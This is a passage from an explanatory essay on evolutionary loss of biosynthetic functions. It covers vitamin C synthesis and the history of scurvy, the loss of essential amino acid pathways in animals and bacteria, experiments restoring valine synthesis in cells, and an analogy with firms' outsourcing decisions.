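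An organism can regain a lost function most easily when the original gene is still there, as it was in the *Chlamydomonas* cells whose transposon cut itself out of METE. Many of D'Souza and Kost's auxotrophs had also kept their enzyme genes, so they might have been able to revert.

Whether another enzyme can replace a deleted one depends on the gene. In Pauli and colleagues' experiment, some tyrosine-dependent cells became independent again even though they had lost a whole gene. This happened more often in pairs than when the cells were grown separately with amino acids supplied. The researchers found no such recovery among 540 colonies of the tryptophan-dependent strain. A cell that has lost a whole pathway would need to replace several steps, and replacing the first might bring no benefit until the others were in place.

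Gene transfer can restore deleted genes that mutation can't. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which two specialised strains lived alternately on naphthalene and pyruvate. Strains that could live without a partner evolved, possibly because cells had regained deleted genes by transfer. But the most likely donor of a missing gene is often the supplier, so the transfer may have to happen before the supplier dies out.

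A beneficiary can also survive without regaining the function if it finds a new supplier that releases enough of the compound. Only 10 of the 91 possible pairs of Mee and colleagues' strains could live on each other's products, by the criteria in *Assumptions on decision making and environment can yield multiple steady states*. *Engineered cross-feeding creates inter- and intra-species synthetic yeast communities with enhanced bioproduction* reports more success with another yeast, *Yarrowia lipolytica*, in which five of 15 pairs grew well together and six grew slowly.

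A long partnership may make it harder to switch to another source of nutrients. When Pauli and colleagues added amino acids to pairs that had evolved together under chloramphenicol or tetracycline, the pairs grew no better in the same drug. Strains that had evolved separately grew much better with the same supplement. The partners seem to have become less able to use amino acids from other sources.

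Stored product can keep a beneficiary going for a while. A cell that has stored enough for eight cells can divide three times before its descendants run out. Bacterial stores of amino acids don't seem to last long, since Ye and colleagues starved their strains for only four to six hours to use up the cells' reserves. A few hours might be enough to outlast a brief interruption, but that is very little time for a useful mutation to arise and spread.

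*Prochlorococcus* has no *katG* left to repair, and a copy acquired from another cell would take many generations to spread. If the bacteria that protect it suddenly disappeared, its survival would depend on whether other species could remove hydrogen peroxide quickly enough.

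## The loss of vitamin C synthesis and the history of scurvy

Humans, like *Prochlorococcus*, have permanently lost an essential gene. It encoded an enzyme for making vitamin C, which most vertebrates produce from glucose in the liver or kidneys. Humans have to get the vitamin from food. Without vitamin C, the body cannot make sound collagen, the protein that holds skin, gums and blood vessels together. This causes scurvy, which is fatal unless the person starts getting the vitamin again.

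### The missing step

Animals make vitamin C, also called ascorbate, in several steps. The enzyme L-gulonolactone oxidase, or GULO, carries out the last one. A review titled *Vitamin C* gives the reaction as:

L-gulono-1,4-lactone + O₂ → L-ascorbate + H₂O₂

For every molecule of vitamin C, the enzyme also produces one of hydrogen peroxide.

Every vertebrate loss of vitamin C synthesis that researchers have traced to a gene involves GULO, probably because the gene has no other known function. *The evolution of vitamin C biosynthesis and transport in animals* (Duque, Vieira and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with the gene for regucalcin, the enzyme one step earlier, which has several functions in mammals. An animal that lost regucalcin would suffer harm that vitamin C in its diet could not repair. Zebrafish and salmon fit this explanation, since they still have the regucalcin gene but no trace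 of GULO, according to *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates* (Drouin, Godin and Pagé, 2011).

In humans, the remains of the gene are on chromosome 8. A working mammalian version has 12 exons, the segments that code for the protein, which is 440 amino acids long. In *Conservation of a Chromosome 8 Inversion and Exon Mutations*, Mansueto and Good (2024) could recognise only six of the 12 in humans and their closest relatives. The Neanderthal copy differed from the human one by four DNA letters and was also non-functional.

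The earlier steps of the pathway may still work in animals that lack GULO. In a master's thesis at McMaster University, Rosemary Yu used a virus to give guinea pigs a working GULO gene. Their livers then made vitamin C, though too little to raise the level in their blood.

### Which animals lost it, and when

Hagfish, lampreys, sharks and lungfish can all make vitamin C, so the ability is probably as old as the vertebrates. Several groups have lost it separately:

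| Group | Estimated date of the loss | State of the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Teleosts, which include most living bony fishes | 200–210 million years ago | No trace found |
| Haplorhine primates (tarsiers, monkeys, apes and humans) | About 61 million years ago | Badly broken |
| Guinea pigs | About 14 million years ago | Badly broken |
| Many bats | Less than 3 million years ago in flying foxes | Broken in some species, nearly intact in others |
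| Some perching birds | Unknown | Unclear |

The date for teleosts comes from the family tree of fishes, while those for primates and guinea pigs come from the broken genes themselves. A working gene changes slowly because selection removes most harmful mutations. Once the gene breaks and the animal does not need it, mutations build up faster. In the simplest version of such a calculation, a lineage has existed for T million years and its gene has been broken for the last t of them. If a working gene changes at a rate f and a broken one at a rate n, the total change is:

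K = f(T − t) + nt

Rearranging gives t = (K − fT)/(n − f). Suppose T is 80 million years, a working gene changes by 0.1% per million years (f) and a broken one by 0.4% (n), and the gene has changed by 26% (K). Then t is (26 − 8)/0.3, or 60 million years.

The result is sensitive to both rates, and *The Emerging Role of Vitamin C as a Treatment for Sepsis* dates the loss in humans' ancestors to between 38 and 92 million years ago. Evidence from living primates narrows this range a little. Pollock and Mullin (1987) tested livers from 15 kinds of prosimian, a traditional grouping of lemurs, lorises and tarsiers, and found the enzyme in all of them except the tarsier. If tarsiers and monkeys inherited a single loss, it happened after their shared lineage split from the lemurs' about 70 million years ago, but before tarsiers and monkeys split from each other.

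### Whether any animals regained it

Drouin and colleagues argue that two bat species regained the ability to make vitamin C. An earlier survey had found no GULO activity in the livers of 34 bat species from six families, which suggested that the ancestor of all bats had lost it. Researchers later found that a fruit bat, *Rousettus leschenaultii*, and a roundleaf bat, *Hipposideros armiger*, had genes that produced a working enzyme. The genes were about one-sixth as active in the fruit bat as in mice, and about one-quarter as active in the roundleaf bat. If the ancestor could not make vitamin C, both species must have regained the ability.

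The group that had discovered the two working genes came to a different conclusion in *Recent Loss of Vitamin C Biosynthesis Ability in Bats* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2011). They sequenced the central part of the gene in 16 bat species and found it intact in 11 and visibly broken in five. They also reconstructed the protein in extinct ancestors. In the ancestor of all the bats they studied, the protein had only two amino acid changes compared with related mammals, whereas in the ancestor of flying foxes, which lived about 3 million years ago, it had 13. They infer that the first bats could make vitamin C and that separate lineages have been losing the ability recently.

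Their account is more convincing. The survey of 34 species included neither of the two bats, so it was weak evidence about their ancestors. Unused genes also decay. The guinea pig's gene has lost its first exon and part of its sixth in about 14 million years. The two bats belong to families that separated more than 50 million years ago, so if their common ancestor had lost the function, the gene would probably have had to survive unused for tens of millions of years in both lines.

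An intact gene can still encode an enzyme that doesn't work. The gene of the large flying fox, *Pteropus vampyrus*, has no obvious break, but at eight positions its enzyme lacks the amino acid that 11 other mammals share. This bat probably makes no vitamin C, so fewer than 11 of the 16 species may be able to make it.

The evidence that some birds regained the ability to make vitamin C is doubtful. Drouin and colleagues list 15 genera of perching birds, of which five make vitamin C and ten do not. Crows and treepies make it although several of their relatives can't, and the same is true of a genus of babblers. Drouin and colleagues count these as two definite regains. They reach this count by treating a regain as about as likely as a loss, but far more mutations can break a gene than can repair it. The same pattern could arise if the ancestral birds made vitamin C and many lineages lost the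 ability independently.

Regaining the function is more plausible where the gene is intact but inactive, because one or two mutations might switch it back on. Henriques, Duque and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple independent L-gulonolactone oxidase (GULO) gene losses and vitamin C synthesis reacquisition events*, argue that some invertebrates have regained the ability to make vitamin C. Humans could not realistically regain it by mutation, because half the gene's exons are unrecognisable.

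### A diet with vitamin C to spare

The most common explanation is that the animals ate so much vitamin C that they no longer needed to make it. Broken copies of the gene then did no harm and could spread by genetic drift.

Wild primates eat a lot of vitamin C. Drouin and colleagues cite daily intakes of 20–30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in gorillas, 88 in howler monkeys and 106 in spider monkeys. According to the MSD Veterinary Manual, 3–6 milligrams per kilogram prevents scurvy in captive primates. A gorilla therefore gets at least three times what it needs, and a spider monkey at least 17 times.

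Drouin and colleagues also point out that no animal known to lack the enzyme has a diet poor in vitamin C, such as seeds alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an animal that can neither make the vitamin nor get it from food dies, so the survivors would all have adequate diets whatever caused the loss.

A better argument is that diet does not predict which species have lost the gene. Some bats that lack the enzyme live on fruit, others on insects, fish or blood. Closely related species with similar diets can differ in whether they make vitamin C, as we would expect if lineages lost the gene at random times once they no longer needed it.

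But if a diet rich in vitamin C were enough to cause the loss, more animals should have lost the gene. Suppose a population has 2N copies of the gene, and each has a probability u of breaking in any generation. The population produces 2Nu newly broken copies per generation. If breaking is neutral, each broken copy has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually replacing all the others, so the expected rate of loss is u, whatever the population's size. If one copy in a million breaks per generation, an unneeded gene should last about a million generations, or 4 million years in an animal with a four-year generation.

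Lemurs have kept the gene for making vitamin C for about 70 million years since their ancestors split from ours, although many eat fruit and leaves. Yang (2013), in *Conserved or Lost*, found that the gene is well conserved in the vertebrates that still have it. It must therefore have been useful to most of these animals most of the time, perhaps in seasons when good food was scarce. Neutral decay remains the best default explanation for the losses, but it requires the diet to have supplied vitamin C reliably for long enough for the gene to decay, and a rich diet on an average day doesn't show that it did.

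### What an animal might gain from the loss

If losing GULO helped an animal, it could have done so by saving glucose, avoiding peroxide or weakening parasites.

Losing the gene for vitamin C synthesis probably saves very little glucose, but the saving may not be negligible. Making a gram of vitamin C takes about a gram of glucose. A 10-kilogram monkey that made 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day would use about 60 milligrams of glucose, or roughly 0.24 kilocalories. If the monkey used 500 kilocalories a day in all, losing the gene would save about 0.05% of its energy. If the whole saving went into extra offspring, the selective advantage (s) would be 0.0005. With an effective population size (N) of 10,000, N × s would then be 5, enough for selection to outweigh chance. If only a tenth of the saving went into offspring, N × s would be 0.5, and chance would determine whether the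 loss spread.

The saving would be larger than this estimate if an animal normally makes more vitamin C than the minimum that prevents scurvy. But animals may also make less of the vitamin when they eat more of it. The *Vitamin C* review reports that the gene's activity in rabbits varies with their intake, so deleting the gene might save little when food already supplies enough.

The peroxide explanation has some experimental support. Bánhegyi, Csala and colleagues (1996), in *Ascorbate synthesis-dependent glutathione consumption in mouse liver*, gave mouse liver cells extra gulonolactone, the raw material for the last step. The cells made more vitamin C, and their glutathione, which protects against oxidation, fell. In membranes from liver cells, making each molecule of vitamin C used up nearly one molecule of glutathione. Adding catalase counteracted the effect.

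So making vitamin C burdens the cell, at least when it has extra raw material, but this doesn't show that a mouse without the gene would have more offspring. Drouin and colleagues reject the explanation altogether, arguing that selection would have prevented bats and birds from regaining a harmful function. That goes too far, because it is disputed whether bats and birds did regain the function, and because a slightly harmful gene can still spread by drift. The explanation is unproven, but nobody has refuted it.

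### Parasites that need the vitamin too

More recent experiments found a surprisingly large benefit to losing vitamin C synthesis. *Loss of vitamin C biosynthesis protects from the pathology of a parasitic infection* (2025) describes infections with *Schistosoma mansoni*, a flatworm that lives in blood vessels and causes schistosomiasis. Much of the damage comes from its eggs, which lodge in organs such as the liver and provoke the immune system. The worm needs vitamin C from its host to produce eggs, because without it females do not properly develop the cells that supply the yolk.

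The researchers infected normal mice and mice without a working *Gulo* gene with schistosomes. Most of the normal mice died, but only 5% of the mutants did, according to UT Southwestern's *Loss of vitamin C synthesis protects animals from schistosomiasis* (2025). Mice that went without vitamin C developed scurvy, so the researchers gave some mutants vitamin C before infection and for the first few weeks afterwards. These mice did not get scurvy, their livers did not enlarge, and their spleens grew much less than those of normal mice, as The Star's *Why humans can’t make vitamin C in our bodies* (2026) reports.

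Michalis Agathocleous, who led the work, attributes this to timing. The worms lay eggs every day, but a vitamin C shortage takes months to make the host ill. An animal could therefore lack the vitamin for long enough to stop the worms laying eggs without developing scurvy.

This is the best experimental evidence that losing the gene can help an animal survive, but it is hard to apply to early primates. The mice benefited because they were short of vitamin C, not simply because they lacked the gene. A monkey that eats many times what it needs would presumably supply its worms with just as much of the vitamin as one that also makes its own. The benefit would depend on recurring shortages, which could cause scurvy if they lasted too long. A shortage can also make mice more vulnerable to bacteria and viruses, so its overall effect would depend on which infections were common.

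Agathocleous accepts that the loss may still have been neutral, since we cannot formally test whether selection favoured it in ancient primates. Parasites could have contributed in some lineages, but a worm that infects mammals does not explain the loss in fishes. Comparisons of species and their genes support neutral decay, and experiments on mice and mouse cells support the peroxide and parasite explanations, but none of this evidence shows what made the broken gene spread in our ancestors.

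### Scurvy at sea

Signs of scurvy usually appear one to three months after a person with normal reserves stops consuming vitamin C. Sailors living on biscuit and salted meat were therefore at risk on long ocean voyages but not on short trips. Commodore George Anson left Britain in 1740 with about 1,900 men on a voyage around the world. About 1,400 of them died, mostly of disease, and scurvy was the main cause. Drouin and colleagues estimate that scurvy has killed millions of people over human history.

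James Lind, a naval surgeon, compared possible cures aboard HMS *Salisbury* in May 1747. He chose 12 sailors whose symptoms were as similar as he could find, housed them together and gave them the same basic diet. He then divided them into pairs, and each pair received one of these every day:

- A quart of cider
- Drops of dilute sulphuric acid
- Vinegar
- Half a pint of seawater
- Two oranges and a lemon
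- A medicinal paste that included garlic and mustard seed

The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men who had eaten it was fit for duty, and the other had recovered better than anyone else in the trial. The pair who drank cider came next, but improved much less.

Lind gave each treatment to only two patients and did not assign them at random. If all the treatments had been useless, there would still have been a 1 in 11 chance that the two men who recovered best belonged to the same pair. The speed of their recovery was more persuasive than their ranking. The design was still remarkable for its time, because every patient had the same illness, diet and quarters, so differences in these could not easily explain the result.

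Lind published the trial in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* in 1753, but still thought the disease had several causes, including damp air and blocked perspiration. To preserve citrus juice for long voyages, he recommended heating it for hours until it became a syrup. Heat and air destroy vitamin C, so the syrup was far weaker than fresh fruit.

### A cure that stopped working

The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice generally in 1795, more than 40 years after Lind's book, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. The Navy had a reliable cure but did not know which ingredient mattered, and many people credited the acid.

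In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from the British West Indies. Lime juice is at least as acidic, so it seemed an adequate replacement. But in 1918, researchers at the Lister Institute in London found in animal tests that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice. The navy's juice was probably weaker still, since processing and storage exposed it to air and sometimes to copper, which makes vitamin C break down faster.

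The mistake went unnoticed at first because steamships had shortened most voyages, so sailors reached port and ate fresh food before their reserves of vitamin C ran out. Polar expeditions went longer without fresh food. Scurvy broke out on the British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76, which had supplies of lime juice, although the sledging parties that suffered most had largely travelled without it. Such failures made doctors doubt that citrus juice had ever been the cure. By the end of the century, a popular theory blamed poisons in badly preserved meat, and explorers concentrated on avoiding contaminated tins.

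In Norway, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich wanted to study beriberi, another disease of sailors. In 1907 they reported that guinea pigs fed only on grain or bread developed something very like human scurvy, and that fresh cabbage and lemon juice prevented it. Their choice of animal was lucky, because guinea pigs have the same broken gene as humans, while rats or mice would have made their own vitamin C and stayed free of scurvy. Researchers could now measure how well a food protected against the disease without testing it on sailors. As *Ascorbic Acid and the Brain* describes, they used guinea pigs to study scurvy well before they knew what the protective substance was.

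Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated vitamin C from ox adrenal glands between 1927 and 1930, but did not at first recognise it. In 1932 his group and Charles Glen King's group in the United States showed that it protected guinea pigs from scurvy. In 1957, as Mansueto and Good recount, Arthur Grollman and Albert Lehninger found the last enzyme in the pathway that makes vitamin C in rats, dogs, cows and several other animals, but not in guinea pigs, two species of monkey or five humans.

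### Depending on food and depending on helpers

In both the loss of GULO and Black Queen loss, an organism loses a function because its surroundings supply the product, which it still needs. The two differ in who supplies the product and in what happens to the supply as the loss spreads.

In a typical Black Queen case, the first mutant to lose a function competes with relatives that still perform it, and relies on what leaks from their cells. A monkey that loses GULO instead gets vitamin C by eating part of a plant, such as a fig tree, that makes it for its own use. The monkey does not compete with the tree for the resources the tree uses to make the vitamin.

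A monkey that makes its own vitamin C supplies almost none to the rest of its troop. In the formula from Morris and colleagues, its leakiness is close to zero, and nearly all of the supply comes from outside the species. A mutant can eat the same amount of fruit whether 1% or 99% of the other monkeys lack the gene. The harm to fitness from losing the gene, C, therefore does not rise as the loss spreads, and negative frequency dependence does not preserve a minority of makers. As long as the diet provides enough vitamin C, drift or a small advantage can carry the broken gene to every member of the species.

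The supplier of vitamin C can also be an animal. Vampire bats feed on the blood of mammals and birds, many of which make their own vitamin C, and a bat that stops making it does not reduce the amount in a cow. The algae that lost METE are more like the bats than the *E. coli* auxotrophs are, because the algae's loss did not remove a supplier.

The difference matters most when the supply fails. The mixed yeast and *E. coli* populations still contained helpers that could multiply during a shortage, but no sailor on Anson's ships had a working copy of GULO that selection could favour.

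## Why animals need amino acids and vitamins from food

The ancestors of humans lost the ability to make vitamin C more recently than they lost the ability to make nine of the 20 amino acids that cells use to build proteins. No animal can make these nine: histidine, isoleucine, leucine, lysine, methionine, phenylalanine, threonine, tryptophan and valine. Nutritionists call them the essential amino acids because animals must get them from food. The name is slightly misleading, since animals need all 20. Plants and fungi can make all of them.

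### When animals lost the pathways

The closest living relatives of animals are choanoflagellates, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. *Gene family innovation, conservation and loss on the animal stem lineage* identified about 1,645 gene families that choanoflagellates kept and animals lost entirely. These include genes from the pathways that make all nine essential amino acids. The ancestors of animals therefore lost these pathways after they split from the choanoflagellates but before living animals diverged from one another.

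Earlier comparisons had pointed to roughly the same period. Payne and Loomis reported in 2006 that animals and several single-celled organisms cannot make the same nine amino acids. Guedes, Prosdocimi and colleagues (2011), in *Amino acids biosynthesis and nitrogen assimilation pathways*, put the first losses slightly earlier, in the group that includes choanoflagellates. The later date is more convincing, because they had only draft genomes for that group, and a gene missing from an incomplete genome may not have been sequenced.

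Estimates in years vary more. Pickard (2025), in *Five hundred million years of hunger*, dates the loss to between 500 and 550 million years ago, while Trolle, McBee and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting essential amino acid biosynthesis in mammalian cells*, put it at more than 650–850 million years ago. Sponges share the loss with mammals, so it must be older than their common ancestor. Many kinds of animal already existed by about 539 million years ago, when the Cambrian explosion, a burst of animal evolution, began, so Pickard's range is probably too recent.

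Guedes and colleagues also found that at least three other branches of complex-celled life, including the one that contains the malaria parasite, separately lost much the same pathways. If these losses were indeed separate, then the ability to make these nine amino acids is especially easy to lose, or losing it is especially beneficial.

Animals also need B vitamins from outside, but there is less evidence about how this began. Animals, like algae, never made vitamin B12, so they did not lose the ability. For the other B vitamins, the best clue comes from organisms that feed by engulfing their prey. *Comparative Genomics of a Bacterivorous Green Alga Reveals Evolutionary Causalities and Consequences* found that this way of feeding allows the loss of genes for making amino acids, vitamins and coenzymes (a type of cofactor).

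### Losing the expensive ones

The functional-outsourcing model tries to explain why animals lost these nine pathways and kept the rest. In the version set out by Kasalo, Domazet-Lošo and Domazet-Lošo (2025), in *Convergence in Amino Acid Outsourcing Between Animals and Predatory Bacteria*, an organism is more likely to lose the pathway for an amino acid under four conditions:

- Making the amino acid takes a lot of energy.
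- Losing the pathway disrupts few other functions.
- The surroundings supply plenty of the amino acid.
- The organism gets its energy by efficient respiration with oxygen.

The last condition follows from how opportunity cost is defined in the model: the energy a cell spends making an amino acid plus the energy it could have gained by burning the raw materials instead. Some of that energy is in NADH, a molecule that carries electrons. In the model, each NADH counts as two units of ATP in a cell that respires efficiently, one in a cell that respires less efficiently and none in a cell that lives by fermentation.

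If an amino acid takes 10 ATP and 20 NADH to make, the efficient cell uses the equivalent of 50 ATP to make it, the less efficient one 30 and the fermenting one 10. The efficient cell therefore saves the most ATP by eating the amino acid instead.

Pickard objects that if the high energy needed to make an amino acid and its tendency to repel water were the only reasons for the losses, tyrosine, cysteine and alanine should be essential too. Tyrosine and cysteine are weak counterexamples because both already depend on an essential amino acid from food: animals make tyrosine from phenylalanine in a single step, and they make cysteine with sulfur from methionine. Alanine repels water but takes little energy to make, so it counts against the part of the explanation about repelling water but not the part about energy.

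Cost is harder to separate from the second condition. Guedes and colleagues note that most of the amino acids animals can still make also have other uses, such as handling nitrogen or making parts of DNA. Animals may have kept the pathways that make these amino acids, whatever their cost, because losing them would have done wider damage.

The model also predicts a change in protein composition. While a cell makes its own tryptophan, a mutation that puts more tryptophan into a common protein wastes energy, and selection tends to remove it. Once the tryptophan comes from food, the same mutation does less harm, so proteins can contain more of the amino acids that take a lot of energy to make. Kasalo and colleagues report that animal proteins do contain more of these amino acids than choanoflagellate proteins.

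Animals must save much less material by not making B vitamins than by not making essential amino acids. An adult human needs several grams of essential amino acids a day but only about 25 milligrams of all the B vitamins together. Any energy saved by losing a vitamin pathway probably comes mostly from no longer building its enzymes.

### Testing the model in bacteria

All animals inherited the same ancient loss, so they count as a single case. Bacteria are a better test because they have lost amino acid pathways many times. *Bacterial Amino Acid Auxotrophies Enable Energetically Costlier Proteomes* covers 980 bacterial genomes. For each species and amino acid, the researchers calculated the fraction of the pathway's enzymes that they could not find. If four out of five enzymes were present, the score was 0.2. They then averaged the scores for each amino acid and compared the average with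 that amino acid's opportunity cost.

Bacteria had lost more of the pathways for amino acids that take a lot of energy to make. Pathway loss had a moderate, statistically significant correlation with the energy respiring cells need to make each amino acid, but a weak, non-significant correlation with the energy fermenting cells need. Species that had saved the most energy by losing pathways also had the proteins that take the most energy to make.

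An earlier study had found no significant correlation between cost and auxotrophy. The researchers could not say why their result differed, but they found an even stronger correlation when they analysed a third group's data on gut bacteria. Errors in detecting auxotrophs are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In a test on 160 species known to make all 20 amino acids, the method wrongly reported a lost pathway in only about 1% of cases. In species with known auxotrophies, it missed about 19% of them.

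The correlation makes it less likely that bacteria lose pathways regardless of how much energy those pathways use, but it can't establish that saving energy caused the losses. Amino acids that take more energy to make tend to have longer pathways, and a pathway with ten genes has about ten times as many targets for a damaging mutation as a pathway with one. Once one gene breaks, the others are useless and decay too. Neutral decay could therefore produce the same correlation.

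The 980 genomes also represent fewer than 980 independent cases. The correlation has only 20 points, one for each amino acid. Three groups with many auxotrophs, the Lactobacillales, Mollicutes and Borreliaceae, supply 155 of the species, and when an ancestor lost a pathway, each of its descendants in the sample counts as a separate loss.

The researchers used the same average scores for respiration and fermentation and changed only the estimated energy needed to make each amino acid. They did not compare respiring species with fermenting ones, so the difference between respiration and fermentation is weaker evidence than it seems.

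The link between lost pathways and energy-intensive proteins also has a rival explanation. Mollicutes and Borreliaceae, which have lost the most pathways and have the most energy-intensive proteins, have DNA that is unusually rich in the letters A and T. Pickard points out that the genetic codes for the essential amino acids consist mostly of A and U, the RNA counterpart of T. A general drift towards A and T would therefore add energy-intensive amino acids to proteins whether or not the cell had saved any energy.

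### Two kinds of predator

Kasalo and colleagues ran a second test that also accounted for the food supply, comparing two related groups of bacteria that hunt other bacteria. Most Bdellovibrionota have to hunt to live, whereas Myxococcota can also scavenge dead matter and survive long periods without food. If a reliable supply matters, those that have to hunt should have lost more pathways.

| | Bdellovibrionota | Myxococcota |
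|---|---|---|
| Species examined | 89 | 203 |
| Average number of amino acids a species cannot make | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Species in which the lost amino acids cost significantly more than the others | 92% | 9% |
| Species in which the lost set was unusually expensive for its size | 61% | 7% |

For the last row, the researchers took the amino acids a species can no longer make and compared the average energy needed to make them with the average for every other set of the same size. For a species that can no longer make eight of the 20, there are 125,970 possible sets.

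The obligate hunters have lost the ability to make nearly the same set of amino acids as animals have, except that they can still make lysine. This is better evidence for the model than the broad survey, because it connects the losses to a way of feeding. But it compares only two groups, and they differ in other ways. Bdellovibrionota stay attached to their prey as they feed, whereas Myxococcota release enzymes around theirs and may lose some of the food.

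### Why animals have not regained the pathways

Animals lack more than 40 genes involved in the nine pathways, according to Trolle and colleagues. Once a pathway is broken, its remaining genes disappear too unless they have another use, according to Guedes and colleagues. For example, many animals still have two enzymes from the pathway for making lysine because these enzymes also help to break lysine down.

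As with bacteria that have lost a whole pathway, regaining one gene would usually not help an animal until the others returned. Even regaining the whole pathway might help only modestly. Suppose an animal's food provides 80% of the valine it needs for full growth, 85% of the lysine and plenty of everything else. If the animal could make valine, its growth would rise from 80% to 85% of the maximum, where the shortage of lysine would limit it. When the animal cannot find food, making valine does not help, because it also runs out of energy and the other eight essential amino acids.

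The supply is also unusually secure. Plants, animals and bacteria all need the 20 amino acids for their proteins, so almost any food made of living cells contains all nine. A predator can switch to different prey and still get the full set. This helps explain how animals as a group have survived five mass extinctions since losing the pathways, as Pickard notes, without ever recovering them.

Animals can get around some of these obstacles by acquiring genes from another organism. *Gene family innovation, conservation and loss on the animal stem lineage* reports that cnidarians, the group that includes corals and jellyfish, regained the shikimic acid pathway from bacteria. Organisms need this pathway to make tryptophan and phenylalanine, but it also leads to other compounds, so cnidarians may still need to get these amino acids from food.

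### Insects that house bacteria

Unlike most foods, plant sap contains very little of the essential amino acids. Many insects that live on sap get the missing ones from symbionts, bacteria that live inside their bodies and pass from mother to offspring. The bacteria already have a working set of genes for making these amino acids, so the insects do not have to regain the genes one at a time.

Some insects need more than one kind of symbiont. The Eisen Lab describes a genome study of the sharpshooter, a sap-feeding insect that depends on two. One, *Baumannia*, makes vitamins and coenzymes but lacks most of the pathways for making amino acids. The other, *Sulcia*, apparently makes most or all of the essential amino acids.

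This supply can also decay. *Sulcia*, now called *Karelsulcia*, also lives in treehoppers. In one treehopper species, *Karelsulcia* has lost two of the seven genes for making tryptophan, and the other five are cut short, according to *Diversity and genomics of bacteriome-associated symbionts in treehopper Darthula hardwickii*. That insect presumably gets its tryptophan from another symbiont or from its food. Such decay is unsurprising in the small bacterial populations inside insects.

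Trolle and colleagues note that a few insects with symbionts have also taken bacterial genes for parts of these pathways into their own genomes. A single gene is more useful to such an insect than to other animals, because the insect's symbionts may already perform the remaining steps.

### Restoring valine in hamster cells

Trolle and colleagues tested whether an animal cell could still use one of the lost pathways. They used Chinese hamster ovary cells, which biologists often grow in the laboratory. These cells lacked three of the steps needed to make valine. *E. coli* uses four genes for those steps. The cells already had enzymes for the last step, because animals use those enzymes to break valine down.

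The researchers joined the four genes to two others and inserted all six into the hamster genome as one piece. They hoped to restore the cells' ability to make valine, methionine, threonine and isoleucine, but succeeded only with valine, and the cells still died when any one of the other three was missing. Over six days without valine in the medium, the number of modified cells rose by 32%, while the number of control cells fell by 88%.

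A rise of 32% in six days is slow, equivalent to doubling about every 15 days. The cells did worse after the researchers moved them to new dishes a few times. They grew better when half of the medium came from earlier cultures of modified cells, probably because it contained valine those cells had released. In this mixture, they doubled every 5.3 days on average for the first 24 days but only every 21 days for the next 25.

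To confirm that the cells were making valine, the researchers fed them glucose and pyruvate containing a heavy form of carbon. The heavy carbon appeared in about 32% of the cells' valine, compared with 86% of their alanine, which hamster cells normally make. One of the intermediate compounds also built up, which suggested that the cells had too little of the enzyme for the next step.

The researchers added more copies of the gene for that enzyme and lowered the isoleucine in the medium, because isoleucine inhibits the first enzyme in the pathway. The cells then doubled every 3.2 days for 39 days without any used medium. They doubled about 12 times, multiplying more than 4,000-fold, so they could not have been living on stored valine. Ordinary hamster ovary cells in complete medium usually double in about a day.

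Animal cells could therefore still use the pathway after hundreds of millions of years without it. The pathway could not easily evolve again because each gene would have to persist before the pathway worked. The researchers could insert all the genes at once, find the slow step and correct it.

When the medium contained valine, the modified cells grew as well as the controls, so any saving from not carrying the extra genes was small. But a difference of a fraction of a percent can be hard to detect by counting cells, and it would be enough for selection to act on in a large population.

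Engineering cells to make all nine essential amino acids would be much harder. Trolle and colleagues chose the four amino acids whose pathways lacked the fewest genes, and three of the four attempts failed. Their best cells made valine but still needed the other eight from the medium, and nobody has yet shown that a whole animal could live on valine it made itself.

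## Outsourcing and fragile supply chains

Firms also stop making things that others can supply. A carmaker that closes its gearbox factory and buys gearboxes instead may save money, but it can no longer build cars if the supplier fails. This resembles Black Queen loss, except that managers choose it and the firm pays for what it receives.

### Whether to make or buy

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm avoids some of this work by employing people who agree to follow instructions within certain limits. But a larger firm is harder to manage, and its managers make more mistakes. Coase concluded that a firm tends to grow until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving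 it to the market or to another firm.

Oliver Williamson built a research programme on Coase's puzzle, which he described in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). His analysis of whether to make or buy rests on asset specificity, as Chassagnon (2021) explains in *Atmosphere, private ordering, and industrial pluralism*. An asset is specific if it is worth much less outside one business relationship, such as a supplier's mould that fits only one carmaker's dashboards. Once the mould exists, either side can press for a better price, because the supplier has no other buyer for those dashboards and the carmaker has no other source. The case for making a part in-house is stronger when the asset is more specific.

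The choice has much the same form as the Black Queen condition, B > C. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year making a part. A supplier charges $85,000, and managing the contract costs another $5,000, so buying saves $10,000, which is B. If the supplier fails, the firm loses $300,000. With a 2% chance of failure each year, the expected loss, C, is $6,000 and the firm should buy, but at 4%, C is $12,000 and the firm should keep making the part. If the firm's own factory can fail too, only the additional risk from buying counts towards C.

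### How firms differ from cells

A firm that stops making a part can gradually lose the ability to make it. Coase points out that a firm can always return to the market if its own production proves too expensive. Bringing production back in-house gets harder with time, because the engineers leave and the firm sells its machines. A broken metabolic pathway decays in a similar way once its remaining genes have no use. But a firm can regain the ability by hiring experts or buying another company, which is much quicker than evolving a set of missing genes.

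A bigger difference is that firms pay their suppliers. When a cell loses a leaky function, its neighbours have one fewer cell helping them. A firm that stops making a part becomes a paying customer, and its supplier can use the extra income to expand and may be able to make each part more cheaply. If the part runs short, its price rises, which encourages existing suppliers to make more and new ones to enter the market.

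The negative frequency dependence that preserves some helpers among microbes is weak or absent among firms. Every carmaker could stop making gearboxes, just as every member of a species could lose the gene for making vitamin C. Higher prices may eventually attract new suppliers, but building a factory can take years, and a carmaker without gearboxes may not survive that long.

Suppliers can also refuse to sell, whereas a bacterium that removes peroxide can't easily stop its neighbours from benefiting. A contract gives the buyer some protection, but Coase notes that forecasting is hard, so the longer a contract lasts, the less precisely the buyer can specify what the supplier should do.

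### Ten inputs and two suppliers

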